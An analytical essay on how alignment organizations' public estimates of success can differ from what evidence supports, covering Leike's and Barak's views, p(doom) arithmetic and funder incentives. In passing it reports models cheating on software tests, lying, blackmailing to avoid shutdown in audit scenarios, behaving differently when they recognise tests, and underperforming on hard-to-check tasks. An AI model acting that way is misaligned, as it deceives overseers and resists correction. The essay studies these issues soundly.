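# Why alignment organizations' public estimates of success may differ from the truth, and how to read them

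## What organizations say about their chances, and how such statements can mislead

In artificial intelligence (AI) research, alignment means making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers or users intend. The term covers the chatbots and coding agents already on sale as well as future systems more capable than people. Most of the worry is about the future systems, because people could no longer check their work just by reading it.

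The organizations that do alignment research and speak about it publicly get their money from different sources. Anthropic (maker of the Claude models), OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT) and Google DeepMind sell AI and depend on customers and investors. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and Redwood Research are nonprofits that depend on donors. Governments fund a few public bodies, including the UK's AI Security Institute and its Advanced Research and Invention Agency. People at all of these organizations sometimes comment on how hard alignment is and how the work is going. Outsiders probably rely on these comments more than they would like, because many of the people who know the technical evidence in detail work for one of these organizations.

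### The forms an estimate takes

A stated estimate is the chance of success that an organization or its staff give in public, sometimes as a number. In July 2023, Jan Leike co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team; he has since moved to Anthropic. In an interview that month, *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (Filan, 2023), he put an 85% chance on some version of the team's plan succeeding at aligning superintelligence, meaning AI vastly smarter than humans, up from about 60% a year earlier.

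Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objects to numerical estimates of extinction risk because a probability from a lab scientist implies expertise, though no field has a track record of predicting AI catastrophes. This is a good reason to doubt the precision of the figures. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), a 10% risk figure can be shorthand inside a lab for enormous uncertainty. Still, a number commits the speaker to a claim, and anyone can compare this year's figure with last year's.

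Verbal judgements are harder to compare. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) reports that MIRI's research scientists currently believe smarter-than-human AI will bring an unprecedented catastrophe if it arrives this decade. It attaches no percentage to that claim. Leike is a rare case where words can be matched to a figure. In the same summer as the 85%, he told Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, that the approach was "pretty likely going to work", but another speaker might use those words to mean 60%.

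An organization can express hope by setting a deadline. In 2023, OpenAI announced that it aimed to solve the core technical challenges of aligning superintelligence within four years, but readers have to guess how likely the company thought it was to meet that deadline. A claim that work is on track is vaguer still, because it needs neither a date nor a probability. One example is the heading "The automated alignment researcher is in sight" in Leike's January 2026 post. The post is one of the fullest recent cases for optimism from inside an AI company.

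### Leike's optimism in 2026 and in 2022

Leike's post *Alignment is not solved* is subtitled "But it increasingly looks solvable". He begins with a worry about reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding results. Developers had relied on it more and more over the previous two years, and some researchers expected it to produce models that act on their own goals and deceive people about it. Models from 2025 gave them reason to expect this. Claude Sonnet 3.7 often cheated on software tests, OpenAI's o3 lied a lot, and early versions of Claude Opus 4 showed record levels of deception, most of which Anthropic mitigated before release. Early in 2025 Leike was nervous enough to write an internal memo, which he now says "didn't age well".

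Leike changed his mind mostly because of a method called automated auditing. One model, the auditor, receives a scenario, such as an imminent shutdown that the target model can prevent only by harming people. The auditor tries to provoke the target into misbehaving, and a third model judges the transcript. By this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, behaved a good deal better than the Claude models released in May, and Opus 4.5, released in November, behaved better still. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored level with Opus 4.5. Leike calls the method very imperfect but the best available.

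Leike addresses the objection that a model might behave well because it recognizes the test. Anthropic found and removed a set of training data that was causing much of this awareness in Opus 4.5. The resulting model was less aware of being tested and less misaligned. His best guess is that test-awareness has some effect, but a small one compared with the progress made. He does not vouch for other companies' models. He also reports that the fixes were simple. To stop behaviour such as blackmailing people to avoid a shutdown, Anthropic added some training examples and prompts, and the rate of such behaviour fell to essentially zero from Sonnet 4.5 onward.

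The other half of Leike's argument is that AI could do the remaining work. He concedes that aligning superintelligence may be extremely hard, but says people need only build a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to do it. He argues that people can still read and understand what a model at that level is doing, and that if humans could eventually work out how to align superintelligence, such a model could too. He cites what Claude already does for his colleagues as a sign that such a model is near. Claude writes almost all their research code, runs standard workflows mostly by itself and reads most of the transcripts. Since Sonnet 3.7, it has passed the team's research brainstorming interview. In an informal poll, alignment managers said they would give up 10–25% of their staff to keep their AI tools.

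Leike adds substantial qualifications. He writes that researchers are still working "on easy mode" because they can understand what today's models produce. Once they can't, improving alignment will feel like raising a score on a test that nobody can inspect or fully trust. He calls this the hard problem and says it remains unsolved. For much of 2025 his colleagues tried to improve models on "hard fuzzy tasks", where no simple check can distinguish good work from bad. They made little progress and don't really know why. Alignment research is itself such a task, but Leike argues that researchers have made parts of it measurable, that judgement calls take little of their time, and that models could try many ideas, filter the results and repeat the interesting ones many times.

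A commenter beneath the post pointed out the weakness in that answer. Human science corrects itself because separate groups make different mistakes. If one model, or a few closely related ones, did all the research, they would share blind spots, and asking the same model to repeat a result would tend to repeat the error. Every stage of research also involves fuzzy judgement, even the choice of what to plot, so nobody could isolate that judgement and check it separately. This seems a serious difficulty for the proposal, and better audit scores do not address it.

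Leike had made a similar case while at OpenAI, giving five reasons in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (December 2022). First, language models already know a lot about human values, and early results had been encouraging. According to human raters, training on human preferences had improved OpenAI's InstructGPT as much as making the model over 100 times larger. Second, the goal was the modest one of building a system that helps researchers make progress faster. Third, judging research is easier than producing it. Leike pointed to reviewers at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, who agreed on accepting or rejecting a paper 77% of the time after about twelve hours of review, though the work typically takes more than a thousand hours to produce. Fourth, researchers could measure their progress and iterate. Fifth, he expected language models to keep getting smarter.

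Much of this survives in 2026, as does the 2022 warning about easy mode, but some of the supporting reasons have changed. In 2022, the helper was meant to be a narrow system that needed no long-term goals, internet connection or freedom to run arbitrary code, and Leike counted such limits among the things that made the job easier. By 2026, the helper writes nearly all the code and runs much of the routine work. The approach was supposed to extend to hard research questions on the principle that judging is easier than producing, but he now reports the least progress on hard fuzzy tasks. His case relies more on evidence from auditing instead. He may be following the data, or he may be keeping a conclusion after some of its premises no longer hold. We can't tell which from the two posts.

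The 2026 post contains no probability, but Leike writes in it that he has never been more optimistic about alignment. Taken literally, that would put him above the 85% estimate from 2023, though he may well have had a different question in mind.

### A less comfortable reading from OpenAI

Two months later Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, published *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), a short post that he presents as a set of intuitions. He agrees with Leike that more capable models have also been more aligned on several measures. But the stakes rise with capability, and Barak does not think alignment is improving fast enough to match them. Models are still sometimes dishonest, attackers can still trick them, and they sometimes collect a reward without doing the task. They fall well short of the reliability that high-stakes uses require.

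His best news is that alignment has kept improving even though models have arguably passed the level at which people can supervise them reliably. He connects this with the fact that models don't scheme or collude much, which lets developers use one model to monitor another. If models started scheming, he warns, even measuring their alignment would be hard. His worst news is that governments and institutions outside the labs show no sign of getting ready.

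The two men differ most over the automated researcher. Barak rejects the suggestion that current alignment is good enough for AI to take over the work. He doubts that the field is missing just one clever idea. He expects many rounds of experiment, in which AI will help without being a "magic bullet", and he points out that companies will meanwhile keep deploying AI in riskier settings. The two could sound quite different even if they agreed on every measurement, because Leike is asking whether alignment is good enough for a particular next step, while Barak is asking whether it is improving as fast as the demands on it are growing.

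### Four quantities that people confuse

A good part of the disagreement in public goes away once one asks what each estimate is an estimate of. Four quantities get mixed up:

- the chance that one agenda succeeds, an agenda being a research program with its own idea of how to achieve alignment;
- the chance that anyone, by any route, solves alignment in time;
- the chance that the world avoids catastrophe;
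- how well today's models behave.

Leike's 85% estimate was for one agenda and had no time limit. In the same interview, Filan mentioned a play-money prediction market that gave the team a 15% chance of succeeding within four years. Leike replied that this could be a much harder question. The two figures are therefore compatible, even though they sounded like estimates for the same plan.

Whether anyone solves alignment in time depends on effort and politics as well as science. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that Stuart Russell, a prominent professor of AI, thinks safe AI is possible but does not expect companies to achieve it without regulation. Someone with that view can sincerely call the problem solvable and still think a solution is unlikely.

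The chance of catastrophe goes by the name p(doom), usually meaning a person's probability that AI causes human extinction or something comparable. A common slip is to subtract it from 100%. If a researcher's p(doom) is 15%, the reasoning goes, the researcher must give alignment, or the researcher's own agenda, an 85% chance. To see what is wrong, let *s* be the chance that anyone solves alignment in time, *a* the chance of catastrophe even so, and *b* the chance of catastrophe if nobody does. Then

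p(doom) = *s* × *a* + (1 − *s*) × *b*.

Two invented forecasters, with very different views of the research, can arrive at the same answer:

| | Forecaster 1 | Forecaster 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The agenda works in time | 30% | 90% |
| Anyone solves alignment in time (*s*) | 50% | 95% |
| Catastrophe despite a solution (*a*) | 4% | 12% |
| Catastrophe without one (*b*) | 26% | 72% |
| p(doom) | 15% | 15% |

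Forecaster 1 expects the agenda to fail but thinks the world will probably avoid disaster anyway, perhaps because governments stop the most dangerous projects or because unaligned systems can be contained. Forecaster 2 trusts the research but worries about what people will do with obedient machines. Subtraction gives the right value of *s* if *a* is zero and *b* is 100%, meaning that a solution guarantees safety and having none guarantees disaster. Few people believe both. Even then, *s* would be the chance that anyone succeeds, and a single agenda contributes only part of that chance.

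Leike himself allowed for this gap in 2023, when he told Filan that technical alignment is one of several things a good future needs, alongside protection against misuse and against an economy of AI systems that serve corporations at people's expense. Conversely, a p(doom) can be low without depending on future alignment research. In January 2026 David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance of AI-caused extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, and Transformer reports that the lower figure assumes no further progress on alignment.

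Even p(doom) can refer to different outcomes. Axios lists the 10–20% that Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel-winning AI pioneer, has given for human extinction beside the 25% that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave for things going "really, really badly", which need not mean that anyone dies. The figures attributed to Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI, also vary widely. Fortune (2023) quoted him as saying that the chance of doom soon after human-level AI might be "50-50". That same year, *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gave his estimate as 10–20%. Christiano's own 2023 breakdown gave 22% for an AI takeover, 20% for most humans dying within ten years of powerful AI, and 46% for humanity irreversibly spoiling its future within those ten years. He added that his answers vary from day to day, from about a third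 to about two thirds.

His recent statements are either conditional or expressed in words rather than numbers. Axios reported that when he joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, he wrote that he expects people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they build it without more robust alignment. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes him describing a "meaningful risk" of losing control in the very near term. It is hard to tell from these statements whether his view has changed since 2023, or in which direction.

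The behavior of today's models is the easiest of the four quantities to measure and the easiest to read too much into. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk from the models that Anthropic had deployed as of that summer. Someone can accept that finding and still worry greatly about later models. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who reviewed the report, writes in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that he thinks current models are pretty well aligned but remains very worried about the future.

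Researchers also dispute the measurements. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* finds that models barely seem to try at tasks whose results are hard to check, and questions how Anthropic described Opus 4.5 and its successor. In a 2026 assessment of cybersecurity incidents, one of which involved its model Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic acknowledged that its audits before release had not revealed misalignment that severe. This directly weakens the kind of evidence Leike relied on in January, though the same assessment found that one fault, biased reasoning, had declined across Anthropic's models over time. *Personal Statement on AI Risk*, by an OpenAI researcher, argues that models now understand their situation so well that tests reveal less and less about how they would act unobserved, and that they will increasingly seem aligned whether or not they are. If this is right,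 good results on today's models will become weaker evidence with each generation.

### Where a gap between statement and truth can come from

Nobody knows the true chance of solving alignment. For present purposes "the truth" can mean the probability that the available evidence supports, as a well-informed person with nothing at stake would judge it. A private estimate is the chance a given person would state if nothing depended on the answer. The distance from statement to truth then has two parts:

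stated − supported = (stated − private) + (private − supported).

Suppose the evidence supports a 50% chance of success, a researcher privately believes the chance is 60%, and the researcher's public remarks suggest 75%. Of the 25-point gap between the evidence and the remarks, 10 points come from the researcher's own overestimate and 15 from the difference between what the researcher believes and what the remarks suggest.

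Five things can open such a gap.

*Lying* is stating an estimate that one does not hold. *Selective emphasis* is saying only true things, chosen to give the audience an impression the speaker doesn't share. *Silence* is withholding or blurring an estimate, and it is called strategic reticence when the speaker does this because of the effect that stating the estimate would have. In each case, the speaker believes something that their public statements don't convey, so in principle a leaked memo or a frank conversation could expose it.

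*Motivated reasoning* is sincerely reaching a belief partly because one wants it to be true. It distorts the belief itself, so a leaked memo would contain the same error as the press release. In 2023, Leike told Filan that his own team should not audit its work because it is "so easy to convince yourself" of whatever you have an incentive to believe.

The people who speak for an organization or a field are not a random sample of those competent to judge. This *selection* can make their average estimate wrong even if each of them reasons carefully and reports honestly.

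None of the five inherently favours optimism. A company may want to reassure its customers, while a nonprofit that raises money to avert a disaster has reason to emphasise it. Commentators can also suspect a company of gaining from alarm. Axios reports that when Hubinger said in September 2026 that he put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%, some commentators saw it as fear marketing ahead of Anthropic's sale of shares.

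### Some hard cases

A company that hires for optimism can end up with a staff of sincere optimists. Suppose a hundred qualified researchers hold private estimates of the chance of success, spread evenly from 10% to 90%, and the company hires only those at 70% or above. The whole group averages 50%, but the company's staff will average about 80%, even if every one of them is truthful and reached their estimate without motivated reasoning. An outsider who hears them all agree has learned mainly what the company's hiring threshold was. The optimists may still be right, but it is a mistake to treat their agreement as independent confirmation. After a few years, motivated reasoning can also play a part, because their salaries and friendships have come to depend on the belief.

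The field's average estimate can also shift because of who leaves. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who had worked at Redwood Research and another safety group, told Transformer that he quit his AI safety job in December because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. He thinks current methods will be enough. If many optimists left for the same reason, the people still in the field would be more pessimistic on average, even if nobody had changed their mind.

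Leike's 2025 memo, in which he shared his worries with colleagues, is a harder case to interpret. He told the public about them in January 2026, when they had largely passed. For some months, his private estimate was probably lower than an outsider would have guessed from his earlier optimism. This is consistent with strategic reticence but doesn't establish it, because people keep half-formed memos internal for many ordinary reasons. Anthropic also doesn't keep every gloomy document to itself. In November 2025, Hubinger published a worried post adapted from one he had written for colleagues about a month earlier, and he thanked Leike among others for comments.

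If Anthropic believed the results of the audits that failed to warn it, and reported them fully, its statement was mistaken and none of the five sources explains the mistake. Ordinary error is not on that list because readers have no reason to expect it to push estimates in one direction. But it is hard to rule out, so a forecast that turns out badly is weak evidence of any of the five.

### Why an organization has no single private estimate

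Only people have private estimates as defined here, so organizations such as Anthropic and OpenAI don't have them, and colleagues within an organization disagree. If half a research team privately puts the chance of success at 90% and the other half at 30%, the average is 60%, which nobody on the team believes. The estimate the public hears then depends on which team member is speaking at the time.

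At Anthropic, Hubinger published a worried post in November 2025, and Leike published a hopeful one eight weeks later. At OpenAI, Barak wrote in March 2026 that alignment was improving too slowly. In September, *An Alien Mind* (2026), by the company's chief scientist, Pachocki, called for stronger safeguards and international coordination. Mowshowitz (2026), in *An Alien Mind: Jakub Pachocki Warns Us*, quotes Pachocki's concern that "no one is prepared" for a continued rapid rise in machine intelligence, but reads him as ultimately counting on automated alignment researchers, an approach on which Barak had urged caution. Meanwhile, Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, reported the company's announcement that its AI agents do three days of work for every day its human researchers put in. An outsider could quote any of these statements from OpenAI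 as the company's view.

Some speakers are careful not to present their own view as their organization's. Wiblin opened his 2023 interview with Leike by warning that he did not know what all his colleagues at 80,000 Hours thought of the Superalignment project, and that some probably liked it more than he did and others less. MIRI comes closer to a collective estimate, since Bensinger and colleagues attribute a view to its research scientists as a group. But a small organization can agree partly because people who disagree leave or never apply.

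## What donors and investors reward

Donors want to know how much difference their money will make, while investors want to know what the company will be worth. An organization that depends on donors therefore has reason to describe the difficulty of alignment differently from one that depends on investors.

### How grantmakers compare causes

Much of the charitable money for alignment comes from donors influenced by effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good it can. One of the largest such funders is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until 2025. Its *Strategic Cause Selection* sets out three criteria for choosing causes: importance (how many individuals a problem affects, and how badly), neglectedness (how little attention and money others give it) and tractability (whether more funding could bring significant progress). Lead poisoning scores well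 on all three, because it causes over 1.5 million deaths a year, philanthropists were spending only about $10–15 million a year on it, and there are proven ways to prevent it. The fund that Coefficient Giving launched in 2024 spent $42 million on the problem in its first year.

Alignment research competes with other causes for funding. *Philanthropic Cause Prioritization* (Oehlsen, 2024) describes how one funder keeps comparing possible additional grants, aiming for a portfolio in which the marginal grant in each area is expected to bring a similar benefit.

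The criteria fit together as an equation, as *Importance, Neglectedness, Tractability (Effective Altruism Definitions Sequence)* explains:

good done per extra dollar = (good done ÷ share of problem solved) × (share of problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources) × (percentage increase in resources ÷ extra dollar).

When a funder scores a grant by multiplying importance, tractability and neglectedness, a very low value for any of them ruins the case. An applicant who calls the danger minor does badly on importance, and one who calls the problem hopeless does badly on tractability. Applicants do best by saying that the danger is large and the work has a fair chance of success. Many sincerely believe this, but they would have reason to say it even if they didn't.

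### Why a middling chance raises the most money

A simple model shows how strong this incentive could be. Suppose the chance *p* that someone solves alignment in time depends on total effort *x* through a logistic function, an S-shaped curve that is flat near zero, steepest in the middle and flat again near one:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*k*(*x* − *m*)))

Here *m* is the effort that gives an even chance of success, and *k* sets how steep the curve is. The gain from one more unit of effort is the slope of the curve:

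d*p*/d*x* = *k* × *p* × (1 − *p*).

Each extra unit of effort multiplies the odds of success by the same factor, so it raises the chance of success most when the odds are near even. Doubling even odds raises the chance from 50% to 67%. Doubling odds of 1 to 49 raises it only from 2% to about 4%, and doubling odds of 49 to 1 only from 98% to 99%.

With *k* set to 1, the gain is 0.25 at 50% and about 0.02 at both 2% and 98%. A donor who believed the stated figure would expect almost thirteen times as much gain from the same money at 50% as at either extreme. The gain is still 0.21 at 30% or 70%, so an organization that privately believes either figure would raise little extra by claiming 50%. At 85%, the figure Leike gave for OpenAI's Superalignment plan in 2023, the gain is about 0.13, half the maximum.

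The model also covers the size of the danger. In the earlier formula for p(doom), *b* was the chance of catastrophe if nobody solves alignment and *a* the chance of catastrophe even if someone does. If *p* takes the place of *s* in that formula, one more unit of effort lowers p(doom) by

*k* × *p* × (1 − *p*) × (*b* − *a*).

The two invented forecasters from that discussion both had a p(doom) of 15%, but a donor should respond to them differently. Forecaster 1 gave a 50% chance of a solution and thought a solution would cut the risk of catastrophe by 22 percentage points, so the benefit of one more unit of research is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.22, or 0.055. Forecaster 2 gave a 95% chance of a solution and a 60-point cut, so the benefit is 0.95 × 0.05 × 0.60, or about 0.029. Forecaster 1's estimates therefore give donors nearly twice as much reason to pay for research.

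In the model, raising the stated chance of success increases donations only up to 50%, and beyond that it reduces them. Raising the stated danger in the absence of a solution increases donations all the way to certainty, as long as donors find it credible. If the model is roughly right, nonprofits have more to gain from exaggerating the danger than from exaggerating their chances of success.

In the model, donors believe what organizations tell them and give where they expect the most benefit. They also all have the same S-shaped curve in mind, which is probably the model's weakest assumption, because *p* alone doesn't determine the slope. A donor might see a 50% chance that alignment is easy enough for companies to manage unaided and a 50% chance that it is impossible. That donor's *p* is 50%, but they would expect extra money to achieve nothing.

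Alignment might instead be like a search for a single idea, in which each unit of effort has the same independent chance of finding it. The probability of success after *x* units is then *p* = 1 − e^(−*kx*), and the gain from one more unit is *k* × (1 − *p*), which is largest when success looks least likely.

| Stated chance of success | Gain on the S-shaped curve | Gain in a search for one idea |
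|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| 10% | 0.09 | 0.90 |
| 30% | 0.21 | 0.70 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 85% | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| 98% | 0.02 | 0.02 |

A donor who thinks of alignment research as a search will fund work with low odds of success if the odds are low because few people have looked. On either curve, an organization that calls the problem almost solved gives donors little reason to pay for more work. Donors are therefore more likely to penalize extreme optimism than extreme pessimism.

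Coefficient Giving similarly says it now puts significantly more weight on importance than it did a decade ago and somewhat less on tractability, because problems that look intractable one year can become tractable a few years later. The neglected causes it prefers include work with "great promise but a low chance of success." A funder like this would penalize an estimated 2% chance of success less than the S-shaped curve implies. But the extra weight on importance increases the reward for stating a large danger.

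### What investors pay for

An investor cares about the level of *p*, the chance of success, and gains nothing from having made a difference. The reward for stating a higher chance therefore keeps rising past 50% instead of peaking there.

Investors are also interested in a different chance, that the company will be able to control the products it sells over the next several years well enough for customers to trust them. A system is hard to sell if nobody can control it or if it can't do much, so companies have reason to talk up both capability and control. Customers' demand for control rewards real alignment work up to a point, since a business that lets an AI agent handle its customer records will pay more for one that does what it is told.

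The chance of extinction probably affects share prices less than one might expect, because in an extinction investors would lose everything whichever company they had backed. Speaking frankly about extinction therefore hurts a company's share price less than speaking frankly about, say, a product that leaks data.

Warning that AI is dangerous can even attract investment. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) cites Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI* on how early OpenAI investors such as Elon Musk repeatedly warned of human extinction. That fear was part of the justification for founding OpenAI in 2015 as a rival to DeepMind, which Google had recently bought. The argument was that someone would build dangerous AI, so careful people should build it first, which would take a great deal of money.

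### Alarm as advertising

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI companies were "gambling with our lives" and adding in the resignation post, "This is not a marketing stunt." Serazio (2026), who studies media and culture, responds in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that such warnings are part of the sell, "intentional or not", so even a sincere one can help sell the product. OpenAI and Anthropic are both aiming for trillion-dollar share offerings. To justify those prices, they need people to adopt AI throughout their working and private lives, which people will do only if they think it is extraordinarily capable. A warning that AI could wipe out civilization suggests that it is also capable enough for everyday tasks such as handling email.

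In Jacobin, Richard Seymour uses the term "criti-hype", coined by Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech, for criticism that feeds hype and feeds on it. Seymour doesn't doubt that Coxon and Hubinger mean what they say. Karpf (2026), in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*, also accepts that these people believe their warnings, but argues that their belief gives no one else a reason to share it. The better critics are therefore alleging selective emphasis or motivated reasoning rather than lying, and an honest speaker's denial does little to answer that charge.

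Critics' favourite example is a television commercial that Anthropic ran during a World Cup quarterfinal in July 2026. Landymore (2026) describes the ad in *New Anthropic Ad Implies AI Could Kill Us All*. It opens on a burning house. A voice asks whether AI can be trusted while what looks like surveillance footage plays. Another voice asks "Who's going to hit the brakes if we need to?" and the ad cuts to a cemetery with hundreds of headstones. The tagline is "There's hope in hard questions."

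The commercial presents Anthropic as a company that takes viewers' fears seriously, and it contains no estimates. In the accompanying announcement, *Inviting hard questions* (2026), Anthropic promises to track and report how it acts on the questions people send in. This fits the idea that safety is a selling point better than the idea that warnings of doom advertise how powerful the technology is. It is unclear whether the commercial worked. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that he had taken it for satire, and Fast Company Middle East's *Advertising isn’t the answer to Anthropic’s hard questions* judged that its "good guy" message clashed with how the public sees the technology.

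Serazio's own research counts against the marketing theory. In more than seventy recent AI commercials, he found themes such as entrepreneurial empowerment and efficiency, which would suit an advertisement for any office product. If fear of extinction sold software, companies would presumably pay to spread more of it. Most of the warnings appear in interviews, essays and resignation posts, where the audience includes recruits, regulators and investors as well as customers. The theory may still hold for investors, who are paying for what a company might become, but the commercials can't show whether it does.

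### Alarm as a bid for regulation

Some people also suspect that companies exaggerate danger to obtain rules that hurt their rivals. Economists call it regulatory capture when an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. Licences, audits and safety reports cost a large company a small share of its revenue, but they could put a start-up out of business. In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He blamed the company for a "frenzy" of state regulation that he said was damaging start-ups. Vice President JD Vance has similarly suggested that AI companies asking for regulation might be trying to crush future competitors (Platformer, *The Trump administration's AI doomer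 moment*). Sacks repeated his accusation in August 2026 (Fortune, 2026).

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, had made the same charge in 2023 against the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Critics of alarm can also have money at stake. LeCun was then chief AI scientist at Meta, which released its models for anyone to download and stood to lose from rules against doing so.

Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, calls all these theories clearly false. He points out that Dario Amodei was debating the risk from superintelligence in 2013, when neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed and Amodei had no job in the technology industry. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he worried publicly about an arms race between developers. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to warn about AI, and Yoshua Bengio, an academic, turned to similar work that year. Both are founders of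 deep learning, and neither needed the warnings to sell a product.

This is good evidence that Amodei did not invent the fear to help his company, but weaker evidence about how the company uses the fear now. Someone who has held a belief since 2013 can still choose when and how forcefully to voice it, and which policies to base on it. Alexander's history does make an innocent explanation more likely, in which people who were already frightened founded companies and some of their existing beliefs turned out to be good for business.

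Warnings also carry risks for a company. A plaintiff can quote them in court to show that the company knew its product was dangerous, and a legislator can quote them in support of a ban. They also read strangely in a share prospectus, where a company has to tell buyers what might go wrong. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) includes a spoof prospectus that opens by offering no guarantee that the company's products will not cause civilization to collapse.

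Anthropic has already suffered politically. Sacks made his accusation in response to an essay in which Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, described being "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading. Lee (2025), in *Anthropic’s AI Principles Make It a White House Target*, saw the attack as the latest step in months of growing frustration. The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* reported that Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas. A company that wanted favours from federal regulators would be unlikely to antagonize the White House. The quarrel is therefore evidence against the capture theory, but it doesn't refute it, because the company might still hope for favourable state laws, as Sacks alleged.

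On balance the incentives seem to explain why companies tolerate public alarm better than they explain why anyone feels it.

### Do funders colour the surveys?

If company staff have mixed motives, one remedy is to ask researchers who don't work for AI companies. Alexander, for example, cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers, mostly academics, in which over half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. But that survey comes from AI Impacts, a research group that has taken money from effective altruist funders, and critics had already complained about its previous survey.

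*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported the earlier survey, which drew 2,778 researchers. Half of them put the chance of such an outcome at 5% or more. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* collected objections to the survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part because many of the questions were asked from the "AI-doomer" perspective and some required respondents to assume that machines will eventually outperform people at every task. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam regretted taking part because the survey asked about extinction without specifying how it would happen. Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face noted that the organizers had left out the main conferences on AI ethics.

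Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that there is little incentive to please funders, since money for this kind of work has been easy to find. Much of the money pays respondents about $50 each, to reduce bias in who answers. She argues that it would be odd to spend $100,000 on reducing a bias and then feel obliged to reintroduce it.

Her checks on the data are more persuasive than this argument about motives. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and about 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few people can have quit because of the questions about extinction. Respondents who had given little or no thought to smarter-than-human machines had the same 5% median as everyone else, and the median was at least 5% in both industry and academia. It therefore seems unlikely that the result came from AI safety enthusiasts responding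 in large numbers.

None of this answers Dietterich's complaint about the questions, which can matter a great deal. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes how a University College London team asked more than 4,000 researchers, in an open question, what worried them most about AI. Only 3% named existential risk. AI Impacts criticizes that survey for its 4% response rate, compared with 15% for its own, but the two results are compatible. A researcher can put a 5% chance on extinction and still worry more about misinformation, which is already happening.

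So funders are most likely to influence which question gets asked, as companies have been known to do when they sponsor drug trials. Readers can correct for this by checking the question's wording, which is much easier than working out whether somebody has tampered with the answers. Looking at surveys from other teams also helps. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), 78% of the experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and the least concerned were the least familiar with basic ideas in AI safety. Learning those ideas may make people worry, or people who already worry may be more likely to learn them.

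### Do funders reward short timelines?

In 2019 Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, argued that money also distorts forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive. A project looks more valuable if its leaders expect success soon rather than in fifty years, so they feel economic pressure to shorten their forecasts. Taylor's example was the Human Brain Project, whose founder predicted in 2009 that it would simulate a human brain by 2019. The project received 1.3 billion euros from the European Union, and by 2013 many people already considered it a failure.

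Fear of rivals can have the same effect. After Japan launched its Fifth Generation computing project in 1982, American companies and the US Defense Department started large programmes in response. The Japanese project fell well short of its goals, and some American scientists later admitted privately that colleagues had perhaps overstated the threat to win government money. Taylor saw a similar pattern in the claim that others would soon build dangerous AI, so careful people needed resources to build it first. Some organizations also kept secret their reasons for expecting AI soon, arguing that publishing them would speed up its development, so nobody could check them. Taylor called the whole pattern a scam but said that most of it was self-deception, not conscious lying.

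One commenter objected that most of the people arguing for short timelines worked at nonprofits, so the pressures on businesses explain little about them. Another replied that nonprofits and academics have even more reason than businesses to call a new technology dangerous, because danger creates demand for their advice. Others said the prevailing bias was towards long timelines, because many researchers remembered earlier collapses in AI funding and thought caution looked more respectable. Another objection was that one could write an equally convincing essay about bias in the opposite direction.

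*Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, which invited readers to refute it, argued that Open Philanthropy had expected AI too late and put the chance of ruin too low, and that these beliefs controlled its funding. If these claims are partly true, money pulls forecasts towards whatever the nearest large funder already believes, rather than in one fixed direction.

The short forecasts have held up better than Taylor expected. Six years later, one commenter admitted to having been "way too bearish" about AI's practical effects and wrote that the boosters, whatever their incentives, had been right about the direction. Taylor may still have been right about the incentives, because people who are paid to say that something is coming will say so whether or not it is, and some of their predictions will come true.

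Short timelines strengthen the case for donating by making the danger more urgent, but weaken it by leaving less time to solve alignment, which lowers *p*. Fundraisers therefore benefit most from a timeline short enough to alarm donors but long enough for their money to make a difference.

### MIRI's success with bad news

If the S-shaped curve is right, an organization that expects alignment research to fail should struggle to raise money. MIRI has been among the most pessimistic organizations in the field for years, yet donors have continued to fund it. In 2021, after acknowledging that its main research programme had disappointed, it announced its largest donation to date, worth about $15.6 million in cryptocurrency. At the end of 2025, while its leaders were saying that superintelligence built with current methods would kill everyone, it opened a fundraiser with a target of $6 million.

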